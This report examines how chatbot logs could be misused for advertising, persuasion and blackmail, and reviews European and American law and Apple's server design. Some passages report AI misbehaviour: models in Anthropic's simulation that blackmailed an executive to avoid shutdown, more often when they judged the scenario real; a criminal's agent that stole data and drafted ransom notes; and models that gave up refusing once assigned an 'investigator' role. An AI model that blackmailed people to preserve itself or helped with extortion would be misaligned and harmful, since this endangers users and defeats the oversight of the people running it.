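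For ChatGPT's current ads, this means keeping advertisers out of the answers matters much more than labelling the ads. A labelled box below an independent answer is closer to the version of the shop that only listed sponsored books first, which had a small effect. Outsiders would struggle to check whether an operator's answers were independent, because a slightly unenthusiastic description of one product looks normal in any single conversation. They would need to compare many conversations or see the model's instructions. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of those instructions, as well as rules that separate recommendations from commercial goals.

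OpenAI has started testing a format that is closer to the persuasive versions. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced Sponsored Agents in September 2026. A user who clicks on an ad can talk to an agent sponsored by the business. The conversation is labeled and separate from the user's conversation with ChatGPT, according to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*. The format was available only from selected advertisers in the United States. People who choose to talk to a company's sales agent presumably expect a sales pitch, which participants in the book experiment did not expect from a shopping assistant. But the agent appears inside an app that many of them trust for neutral advice, and the experiment is a reason to doubt that the label will do much to keep the agent and ChatGPT separate in their minds.

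### Does personalizing an ad make it work better?

Research on ordinary advertising mostly finds that personalized ads are more persuasive than generic ones. In *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) combined 53 experiments and found that personalized ads were generally better at changing consumers' attitudes and stated intentions. They worked better because they seemed more relevant. How intrusive the ads seemed did not explain the effect, which is some evidence against the idea that using personal data in ads usually backfires.

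However, people don't always buy what they say they intend to, and an experiment on real platforms was less encouraging for advertisers. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had three models, including GPT-4o, adapt ads to four demographic groups, then ran the ads on Meta's platforms. The models changed the tone, added themes meant to interest the group, or emphasized different parts of the source material. The personalized ads did not get significantly more engagement than the generic ones, and some kinds of personalization reduced engagement in some groups. Surveys about the ads' appeal did not always match how people responded to them on the platforms, so some of the experiments behind the more favorable result may have overestimated the effect on behavior.

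The two findings are compatible if relevance comes mainly from what an ad offers rather than how it is worded. A hiker may welcome an ad for boots and not care whether it uses youthful language. El Fraihi and colleagues tested only wording and emphasis, and only for broad groups, so their result does not rule out a benefit from tailoring an ad to one person's chat log. Meta's system also uses its own predictions of relevance to choose who sees each ad, which may reduce the benefit of better wording. The personalized wording shifted delivery toward the intended group by up to 8%, even though the researchers had not told Meta whom to target.

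### What a log would add for an advertiser

Chat logs are most useful to advertisers for finding likely customers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an ad for hiking boots sells a pair to one in ten people who are already looking for boots, and to nobody else. If 2% of all users are looking for boots, showing the ad to 10,000 random users reaches 200 people who are looking and sells 20 pairs. If 10% of users whose past chats mention hiking are looking for boots, showing the ad to 10,000 of those users sells 100 pairs. Sales are five times as high, although the ad is no more persuasive to anyone who sees it.

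This gives an operator a good reason to keep and use old chats, but the current conversation is often more useful for targeting ads. Someone asking ChatGPT which boots to buy is a better prospect than someone who mentioned a hike last spring, and the system can identify that prospect without a log. Old chats should help most when the current one is about something with no obvious product, such as a history essay. But Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* notes that in such conversations a chatbot can use advertisers' data about people's behavior elsewhere. If purchases work like the film and book choices discussed earlier, that data may also be a better guide to what people will buy than months of chats.

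Chat logs can show why someone might be easy to exploit, which purchase records rarely do. A log can show, for example, that a nurse is behind on the rent after a divorce and has twice asked whether payday loans are a bad idea. An ad system that uses past chats could learn that people like this click on loan ads, even if no one instructed it to look for desperation. OpenAI sets strict conditions for financial services advertisers and says it will prevent overly narrow targeting, which should reduce this risk. But neither company lists money trouble among its sensitive topics.

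A log would not give advertisers control over the chatbot's advice. In the book experiment, that control came from an instruction to promote certain products, which an operator could give without keeping any logs. European law restricts some manipulative techniques regardless of what data they use.

Advertising could also make everyone's logs more useful for training a persuasive model, because it can supply some of the evidence that ordinary logs lack about whether persuasion worked. OpenAI already offers tools that report what people do on advertisers' websites after seeing an ad, which it uses to measure and improve campaigns. If an operator linked these reports to conversations with sales agents, it could train the agents on which arguments preceded a purchase. OpenAI has not announced any plan to do this. The method would resemble the use of a reward model in the UK experiments, with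 sales in place of opinion ratings.

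## Blackmail with private records

A blackmailer needs only a secret and a believable threat to reveal it, not a good argument or a psychological profile. The closest precedent for blackmail with chat logs is the theft of patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. The thief tried to extort money from the company and then from thousands of its patients individually.

### The theft from Vastaamo

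In November 2018, the Finnish hacker Aleksanteri Kivimäki downloaded Vastaamo's patient database, which held personal details and notes of visits for about 33,000 people. The district court's judgment, Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus' *Tuomio R23 3965* (2024), sets out the charges. According to the prosecutors, he had searched the internet for servers with open ports and passwords that were missing or easy to guess.

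Almost two years later, in the autumn of 2020, Kivimäki demanded 40 bitcoin (€366,000) from Vastaamo in return for not publishing the records. The company did not pay, so he put 100 patients' records online on October 21 and another 100 the next day. On October 23, he started a program meant to release 100 more each day, but one of its commands published the whole database at once.

The next day, he emailed the patients and threatened to publish their records unless they sent him €200 or €500 in cryptocurrency. According to the dates in the charges, he had already put those records online by mistake. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* instead describes the publication as a response to patients who refused to pay. If the charges have the order right, he could no longer keep the records private even if patients paid, though few of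 them could have known that.

The charges list 20,745 attempts to extort patients who did not pay and 20 cases in which the patient paid. That is about one payment per thousand demands, and the payments totalled between €4,000 and €10,000. Other patients may have paid without telling the police, but the scheme almost certainly earned far less than the sum demanded from the company.

The harm to patients was much greater than his profit. About 24,000 people filed criminal complaints, and the district court called the crimes "ruthless" and "very damaging", according to Newsday. Many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. Whether or not they paid, victims had to live with the possibility that a relative or colleague would read their notes.

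In April 2024, the district court sentenced Kivimäki to six years and three months in prison. In February 2026, the appeal court upheld all the convictions and raised the sentence to six years and eleven months, according to the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset. It took one month off the seven-year maximum because he had agreed to compensate some of the victims. On July 13, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, which made the sentence final, as Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reported. Kivimäki has always denied the crimes.

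The appeal court released him from custody in September 2025, and police issued a wanted notice after the Supreme Court's decision. His lawyer believes he is abroad. According to MTV Uutiset, he had already served about two years and seven months, and Finnish law treats him as a first-time offender, who serves half the sentence in prison. He therefore has less than a year left to serve there. MTV Uutiset also reported that prosecutors have charged a man living in Estonia with aiding the attempted extortion of the company.

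### Leaks of companion-chatbot conversations

The chat logs most like therapy notes probably come from companion chatbots, which act as a friend, lover or therapist. Several of these services have exposed their users' conversations, but there is little evidence that anyone then blackmailed the users.

The best-known case is Muah.AI, an "AI girlfriend" site hacked in September 2024. The breach exposed 1.9 million email addresses together with prompts for AI-generated images, according to *Muah.AI Data Breach* on Have I Been Pwned, a website that tells people whether their data has leaked. Many of the prompts were sexual, and many described the abuse of children. Some of the email addresses appeared to contain users' real names.

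Reports of extortion appeared within weeks. *The muah.ai data breach*, by the law firm Linklaters, mentions reports that blackmailers had asked IT staff for access to their employers' systems, which could be worth far more than the employees' savings. But Deccan Herald attributes the extortion claim to a single social media account. *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024), by the security company Malwarebytes, noted that nobody yet knew whether the extortionists were using people's activity on the site or only their leaked email addresses. Blackmail with the contents of these chats is therefore plausible but unproven.

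In other cases, only researchers are known to have found the data. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reported that Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat left intimate conversations from more than 400,000 users on an unprotected server. The exposure included 43 million messages and 600,000 photos, according to Biometric Update. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app with a claimed 50 million users, exposed hundreds of millions of messages, including requests for help writing suicide notes. Researchers who find an open server often can't tell whether a criminal found it before them.

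In April 2026, somebody posted MyLovely.AI's database on a dark web forum, giving criminals an easy opportunity for blackmail. The database covered 106,362 users and linked their email addresses to the exact prompts they had typed, according to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026). A leak can also expose people who never used the service. Users of FlirtAI upload screenshots of their private chats, including the other person's messages, to get advice on what to write next. The app left 160,000 of these screenshots open to anyone, according to TechRadar's *AI ‘wingman’ app leaks 160,000 screenshots of private chats*.

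Of these leaks, only the one at Muah.AI seems to have led to reports of extortion. The true number of victims could be higher, because people who pay to keep a secret have good reason not to tell a journalist or the police.

People who send extortion emails after a leak may not have read any of the recipients' private records. In July 2026, scammers emailed people whose addresses were in data leaked by the hacking group ShinyHunters and demanded $2,000 in bitcoin within 48 hours. They claimed to control the recipient's camera and microphone, but ThaiCERT's *Data Leaked by ShinyHunters Used in Sextortion Email Scam Demanding USD 2,000* (2026) found no evidence that they had access to any device. The leaked data came from companies such as Amtrak and Panera Bread, which hold little intimate information. Malwarebytes' *Sextortion scammers are exploiting ShinyHunters data leaks* found no activity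 at the bitcoin address it checked.

Hunt's *The opportunistic and empty threat that is data breach victim extortion* reports that after an older leak at Patreon, a site where fans pay artists, several victims received extortion emails with the same supposedly unique payment address. A blackmailer who gives everyone the same address will struggle to tell who has paid, so he probably has no plan to carry out the threat against those who haven't. A threat is much harder to dismiss when it quotes the victim's own words, which a blackmailer can take from a stolen chat log.

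### Letting a model sort the stolen data

Kivimäki demanded €200 or €500 from patients, a trivial amount for some and more than others could afford. Setting a different amount for each person would have meant reading the files. At 15 minutes per patient, reading 33,000 files would take 8,250 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, most of which a language model can do instead.

At least one criminal has used a model to blackmail victims with private records, although the victims were organizations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the case under the heading "Vibe hacking". The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to The Japan Times (2025). Claude helped decide which data to take. According to The Hacker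 News (2025), it then extracted thousands of individual records, some of them medical, and analyzed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and Claude wrote a customized ransom note for each victim.

Those figures are what the criminal hoped to get, not what anyone paid. But the same steps would work on stolen chat logs. The small models that imitated ChatGPT's note-taking needed less than half a second per prompt, so finding messages about affairs or crimes in a large collection would be quick and cheap.

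Selecting victims could make blackmail far more profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blackmailer emails 20,000 people a demand for €200 and one in a thousand pays, bringing in €4,000. If a model instead finds the 200 people with the most to lose, and 5% of them pay €5,000 each, the blackmailer collects €50,000 from a hundredth as many emails. Sending fewer emails might also attract less attention from the police.

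Anthropic could discover this criminal because he used its service. It would have been much less likely to notice someone running a freely downloadable model on their own computer. These models are weaker than the leading commercial ones, but finding a confession in a chat log is much easier than breaking into a hospital's network.

### When the model makes the threat

A model could also blackmail someone without a criminal directing it. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested this in simulations with 16 models from several companies. Each model ran the email system of a fictional firm and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it, and others showing that the same executive was having an affair.

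Many models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had told them to use blackmail. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage made it less common but did not stop it.

These percentages don't measure how often a working assistant would blackmail its user. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect its goal, and acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together could have hinted to the model that it should connect them. A real inbox, by contrast, contains thousands of irrelevant messages. Anthropic also said it knew of no such behavior outside simulations.

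In one version of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that the scenario was a test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models knew they were in a test and were playing along. But it is only a correlation, and a model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its behavior.

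Newer models do much better on this test. In *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had avoided blackmail in all its runs. But the scenario is now famous, and a model that recognizes it may behave better than it would in an unfamiliar situation. The gap between 55.1% and 6.5% is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

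The model in the simulation came across the executive's secret while handling the company's mail; he had never confided in it. An assistant with memory might already have notes on its user's secrets, but an ordinary chatbot usually can't contact the user's spouse or employer on its own. Limiting which messages an assistant can send without approval would therefore reduce the risk of blackmail even if its memory stayed the same.

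### Chatbots designed to extract secrets

Most of the leaked conversations came from services that only stored what people typed. An operator that wanted secrets could instruct its chatbot to ask for them. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at King's College London with 502 people, who thought they were just trying out a chatbot.

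The researchers built 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three freely downloadable models. The models refused plain requests to collect personal information but complied when the instructions gave them a role such as "investigator" or "detective". Another program then counted the personal details each participant had revealed.

Some participants admitted afterwards that they had made details up, and the researchers confirmed 40 such cases by comparing the chats with the recruitment website's records. The last column shows which chatbots those 40 people had used:

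| Chatbot | Its instructions | Personal details collected | Confirmed cases of fake details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chat normally | Fewest | 3 |
| Direct | Openly ask for personal information | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Help with the request, then ask | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Help, sympathize, share stories about other people, promise confidentiality, and ask | More than benign, fewer than the other two | 4 |

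King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) says that the malicious chatbots drew out up to 12.5 times more personal information, and calls the reciprocal one the most effective. It drew out the fewest details of the three malicious versions, but people saw less risk in talking to it than to the other two, trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot, and rarely lied to it. That honesty matters more to a blackmailer than the number of details, because invented secrets are useless for blackmail.

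Zhan and colleagues also offered some people a more personal experience if they filled in an optional form before chatting. Only 24% entered anything, while more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something. The form was easy to skip and appeared only once, but the chatbots kept asking, so persistence may explain part of the difference.

The participants mostly revealed their age, hobbies and country, none of which would support a blackmail threat. They revealed their health or income less often. But the conversations were part of a study that lasted about 20 minutes, and people who talk to a companion chatbot every night have far more time to come to trust it. The larger Llama model also extracted more than the two small ones without making people noticeably more suspicious, so current models might extract even more.

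False promises of confidentiality also occur outside experiments. Seewa AI, a companion service that Noé Campo built in three weeks, told users that their conversations were encrypted and would stay between them and their companion. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that Campo could read every message and see every photo. He told the reporters that he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible. Nothing suggests that he meant to exploit what he saw, but a less scrupulous developer would have had the same access.

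### How chat logs compare with therapy notes

In some ways a chat log is better material for blackmail than the Vastaamo files. Therapy notes summarize what a patient said, while a log preserves the user's own words, with dates. It can also contain things that would rarely come up in therapy, such as a trade secret pasted in for editing or a question about hiding income from the tax authorities.

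Chatbot logs are easier to deny than therapy notes. A clinic knows who its patients are, and few people would doubt a therapist's record that a named person came for treatment. A chatbot account may show only an email address, and several members of a household may share it. Much of what people type is also fiction. A message that reads like a confession to adultery may be part of a novel the user is writing, and companion chats are largely role-play. Victims can also claim the whole log is forged, since anyone can now fake a convincing conversation in seconds.

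These weaknesses protect users less than they might seem to. A blackmailer only has to make the victim fear that a spouse or employer will believe the log, not prove anything in court. A spouse who recognizes private details in it is unlikely to accept that a stranger invented them. Even fiction can be used as a threat, since many people would be more ashamed of a sexual fantasy than of having seen a therapist. A wrong guess also does a blackmailer almost no harm. A badly tailored advertisement may lose a customer, but a blackmailer who threatens a novelist over a fictional affair loses only a target who would not have paid.

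The victims' ability to seek help may matter most. Vastaamo's patients had done nothing wrong, the whole country knew about the theft, and about 24,000 of them went to the police. Some Muah.AI users could not safely do that because their prompts asked for sexual images of children. Linklaters points out that making or possessing such images is a serious crime in Britain, even if a computer generated them. Someone who has asked a chatbot how to stay in a country without a visa has a much more sympathetic secret, but can also be afraid to go to the police. A blackmailer could use a model to search thousands of logs for people with that fear.

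A small theft that gets no publicity has fewer victims than a large leak, but it may put more pressure on each of them. When 33,000 patients' records leak together, each patient can expect some sympathy and a good chance that nobody will look up their file. Someone whose chatbot log a thief has quietly taken, perhaps from a shared laptop, can't count on either.

Both kinds of theft are possible only if somebody has kept the text. Kivimäki could threaten more than 20,000 people because Vastaamo stored their records in one database, which he copied within two days. If the notes had been only on each patient's phone, he would have had to break into the phones one at a time, for a ransom of a few hundred euros each.

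## European law on data minimization and manipulative AI

European law, mainly the GDPR, limits how much data a company may keep about people and how it may later use that data. Since 2025, the AI Act has also banned some ways of using AI to influence people, whether or not the system has any data about them.

### What the GDPR requires of a chat log

Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most here:

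- Purpose limitation means that a company must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not later use it for an incompatible one.
- Data minimization means that it may collect and keep only what that purpose needs.
- Storage limitation means that it may keep data that identify people only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR gives no number of days, so the operator has to choose a period and be able to defend it.

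Every use also needs a legal basis, such as consent or "legitimate interest", which lets a company process data for its own reasons unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them. Article 9 forbids any use of specially protected categories of data, such as health data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Explicit consent is the exception most likely to fit a consumer chatbot.

The same rules cover a log, a memory and a guess about the user, but they have different effects on each:

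| Rule | Conversation log | Memory entry | Inferred trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Answering a question doesn't automatically justify advertising | Carrying a fact into later chats is a further purpose that users must know about | Profiling needs a justification of its own |
| Data minimization | The operator may keep what the service needs | A useful allergy is easier to justify than a diagnosis mentioned in passing | A guess that no answer depends on is hard to justify |
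| Storage limitation | The user's wish to reread old chats can justify a long period | The entry should go when it is out of date | The guess should go when nobody needs it |
| Access | The user can get a copy | The user can get a copy | The user can get a copy, even of something they never wrote |
| Erasure | On request, with exceptions | On request, with exceptions | On request, with exceptions |

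EU data protection law also covers traits inferred about a person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, in a case about an exam script, that opinions and assessments about a person are personal data. In 2022 it held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a protected fact only indirectly, and in 2023 that this applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. An operator that labels a user as probably depressed because of their late-night messages is therefore handling health data, even if the user is not depressed. The right of access is weaker in practice, because a model that infers the trait anew in each conversation may leave no record for the operator to disclose.

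The right to erasure also has exceptions, such as for data an operator needs for a legal claim. The American court order discussed earlier overrode deletions that European law provides for.

### A mention of depression, two years later

Suppose a woman in France asks a chatbot to improve a letter asking her employer for shorter hours, and mentions that she has depression. The operator needs this fact to write a good letter. Article 9 of the GDPR still applies, and it isn't obvious that typing a diagnosis into a chatbot counts as explicit consent to its processing.

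She may want to find the letter again, which is a decent reason to store the chat but not to save a separate note that she has depression, as ChatGPT's memory might. She didn't ask for a note, and the letter is finished.

Two years later, the operator wants to use the fact about the user's health. If she asks for advice on returning to full-time work and has clearly agreed that the chatbot may remember health information, using it is probably lawful and might well help her.

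Advertising is much harder to justify. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, the operator has to consider how closely the two are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the user, and what safeguards exist. Almost all of these factors weigh against using her two-year-old remark about depression to sell her something. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court of Justice also held that data minimization prevents a social network from using all the data it has on someone for targeted advertising without limiting how long it uses the data or which types it uses. Explicit consent could satisfy Article 9, but the operator would still have to respect those limits. The user can also object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason.

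The operator might instead want to train a model on the chat. The GDPR would no longer apply if the text were truly anonymous, but the profiling experiments suggest that removing names from a long history rarely makes it anonymous. If the text isn't anonymous, the operator needs both a legal basis for training and an Article 9 exception for the information about depression. EU governments are now trying to make the legal basis easier to establish.

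### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans several uses of AI. Two of the bans concern influence, and both have applied since February 2, 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

To show that a chatbot breaks the ban on manipulation, a regulator has to establish all of the following:

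1. A company put the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect was to distort someone's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The person therefore made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
5. The decision caused significant harm to them or to someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

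The company need not have intended the harm. This matters for models that learn manipulative behavior from user feedback without being instructed to, as the small models trained by Williams and colleagues did.

The second ban covers AI that exploits, by any technique, a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires a material distortion of behavior and significant harm. Long-lasting depression could count as a disability, and severe poverty as an economic situation. Loneliness, grief and a recent divorce aren't on the list, although chat logs often reveal them. Exploiting those would fall under the bans only if it met the conditions of the first.

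Suppose the operator tells its chatbot to sell coaching courses, and the chatbot uses the Frenchwoman's old remark to sell her one for €3,000. It waits until she writes that she had a terrible day, then falsely tells her that the last place will be gone tonight. The false deadline is deceptive, and €3,000 could be a significant loss for someone on reduced pay. If the chatbot truthfully described a course that suited her, neither ban would apply, although the GDPR might still forbid using the diagnosis.

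The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), but regulators will probably follow them. The guidelines do not treat personalization as manipulative in itself. Ads based on a user's preferences are acceptable if they avoid manipulative techniques and do not exploit the protected vulnerabilities. But highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data count as manipulation if they influence that person to the point of significant harm. How serious a harm is depends partly on how long it lasts, whether it can be undone and how vulnerable the person is.

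The ban's threshold of significant harm excludes many cases. The ban would probably not cover the chatbot that covertly promoted sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, because a disappointing e-book is not a significant harm. An older consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, could cover it. The directive treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading if it is likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy, and it doesn't require proof of significant harm. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on specially protected data, which may explain Meta's list of excluded topics.

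Proving that a particular person would have decided otherwise is also difficult. An experiment can compare thousands of users with a control group, but a regulator looking at one sale has only the conversation, if it still exists. The GDPR is easier to enforce in this respect because the operator must show that its use of the data was lawful.

### Fines and a failed case

Most of the well-known European cases against chatbot companies come from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. It began investigating OpenAI after a bug on March 20, 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. Ten days later it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, mainly for not reporting the breach to the Garante, training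 models before identifying a legal basis, explaining its data use badly and not checking users' ages.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled that decision on March 18, 2026, because it found the Garante no longer had the power to make it. A company that processes data across the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main European office. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland's authority formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante started formal proceedings. The Garante argued it could still punish violations that were complete by then, and that it had already sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. The judge held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

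The court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) points out. The ruling also lets a foreign company take a pending case away from a national authority by opening an office in another EU country. This rewards companies for settling where they expect the mildest regulator, though it may be what the law requires.

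The Garante has been tougher on companion chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing and had an inadequate privacy notice and no effective age checks. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the reasons included poor information for users, weak protection of minors and a late risk assessment. The Garante also restricted two Chinese companies' use of Italians' data in the chatbot DeepSeek, according to its review of 2025 (Garante Privacy, 2026).

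Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors", which slightly understates enforcement if companion apps count. But the Italian cases concerned notices, legal bases and children's access, and none involved an operator using people's own chats to influence them.

The AI Act may be less prone to disputes over jurisdiction. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots made by the same company as the model behind them, such as OpenAI's, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

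### The proposal to make AI training easier

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of simpler digital rules. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. It delays several obligations but keeps the bans on manipulation, and it adds a ban on "nudifier" apps, as the title of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) indicates.

The part of the EU's Digital Omnibus that would change the GDPR is not yet law. One clause would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Member states explicitly opposed this in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, and a draft of May 21 still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Irish government revived the clause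 after taking over the Council presidency in July, and on October 21 the Council adopted a version as part of its negotiating position. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two then have to agree on a text, so the clause could still change or disappear.

Commentators disagree about how much the clause would change. Max Schrems, the activist behind the ruling on Meta's advertising, argues in noyb's *AI* that companies could use practically everything they have ever collected, including chats written decades ago, as long as the purpose involves AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) presents the clause as a smaller step because many companies already base their AI training on legitimate interest, and the clause would settle a legal argument in their favor. The main uncertainty is whether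 companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of users. The clause refers to the part of the GDPR that contains this test, which suggests that they would. But EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that courts could read the Commission's version as a presumption that such processing is lawful.

The Council's text would also give users less say than the Commission's original proposal. The Commission's version gave people an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The Council's refers only to the GDPR's existing right, under which people must give reasons relating to their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The clause would not stop operators such as OpenAI from keeping their own opt-outs, but an objection made after training comes too late to remove what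 the model has learned.

The word "operation" may matter more than "development" for the use of profiles, because it could cover a memory feature that builds one for each user. Specially protected data would still need an exception, although *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the Council also wants to allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. The Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, under which a company could have treated chats without names as outside the GDPR if it could not identify the people who wrote them.

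The Council wants to let websites measure their audience without asking for consent. On many chatbot sites, analytics scripts have collected conversation titles. The exemption should cover only what is necessary to count visitors, which doesn't include conversation titles. Still, Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers start only after a user accepts optional cookies, so removing the consent request could expose people who would have refused.

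### American laws on companion chatbots

The newest American laws regulate chatbot conversations more than the logs of them. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they aren't talking to a human. A similar California law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It adds protections for minors, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

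Neither law limits how long an operator keeps chats or forbids it to use them for tailored persuasion. California's general privacy law partly fills the gap by letting residents ask many companies to delete their data or limit the use of sensitive details. But the right to sue gives Californians a quick way to hold a company responsible for harm, without waiting for a lead authority in another country. European regulators have struggled to provide this.

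### What stricter rules would cost

The case for stricter European rules is that users have little way to check whether operators comply with the GDPR. An operator can claim that a new use of chat logs is compatible with the purpose for which they were collected, or that a retention period is necessary, and years may pass before a regulator or court reviews the claim. A fixed limit, such as automatic deletion after a year unless the user chooses otherwise, would be much easier to enforce, as would an outright ban on using remembered health or money problems to sell things.

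Deletion has drawbacks for users and researchers as well as fraud investigators. Someone with a chronic illness may rely on a chatbot to remember which treatments failed, and would lose that record if they missed the deadline. Without old chats, a chatbot could miss signs of a crisis that builds over months. Researchers would have less to study, since work such as the audit of ChatGPT's memory depends on those chats.

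These drawbacks are smaller than they first look, because different purposes can have different rules. The GDPR already treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for if researchers apply safeguards, and an operator could keep security records apart from the data it uses for memory or advertising. Small companies might find this separation expensive, but Schrems argues that loosening the rules would mainly help the largest American companies, since few European firms have comparable data or money.

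A ban on exploitative uses would take the least away from users, who could keep every memory that makes the chatbot helpful. It would deter an operator that fears fines, but not someone who steals the logs.

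## On-device models and servers that keep no record

Some companies now let people use a chatbot without leaving a readable log on their servers, which protects old chats from both thieves and the company. They either run the model on the user's phone or computer (on-device processing) or send the conversation to a server designed to discard it, and Apple does both.

### What fits on a phone

If the model runs on a phone, the text never needs to reach the operator. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's technical account of its server system, adds that data kept only on users' devices has no central point that an attacker could target.

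Memory is the main limit on running a model on a phone. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes. One with 70 billion takes up 35, which is more than an ordinary phone has. Google runs some of the models behind its Pixel 10 phones in its data centers for this reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data* (2025). A small local model gives worse answers to hard questions, so its users have a reason to go back to a bigger one elsewhere. Small models can still be persuasive. In the UK experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters moved political opinions by about 6 points without a reward model.

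*Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple announced a new version of its assistant, Siri, and five new models in June 2026. Apple developed the models with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. Some requests run on the device and others on Apple's servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the hardest requests, such as tasks that involve several steps and tools, go to Google's data centers.

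### How a question passes through Private Cloud Compute

A server has to decrypt a question to answer it, so encrypting the question in transit doesn't stop the operator from keeping a copy. An operator can promise not to log conversations, but outsiders usually can't check. Even a sincere promise can fail, because engineers fixing a fault may accidentally record thousands of requests. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that the phone can check what the server will do before sending it anything.

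Suppose someone asks Siri how to tell their employer about an illness, and the phone needs a larger model to answer:

1. The phone checks the software on the available servers. Each server provides a signed statement, called an attestation, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the code it is running. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint. Apple lists the fingerprints of its approved software in a public log and can't remove an entry without detection. The phone sends nothing to a server whose fingerprint isn't in the log.
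2. The phone encrypts the question so that only a small group of servers it has checked can read it. The machines that pass the question along don't have the keys.
3. A relay run by another company removes the phone's internet address. The request carries no name, only a single-use token that proves it is valid without identifying the user.
4. The server decrypts the question, answers it and deletes both. It has no general-purpose logging, and Apple's staff can't log in to it remotely. It also creates new encryption keys for its disk at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

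Hiding the sender also makes it harder to spy on a specific person. An attacker who had taken over a single server couldn't direct a politician's questions to it, because the machine that assigns the servers receives nothing that identifies the sender. The attacker would have to break into much of the system, which Apple would be more likely to notice.
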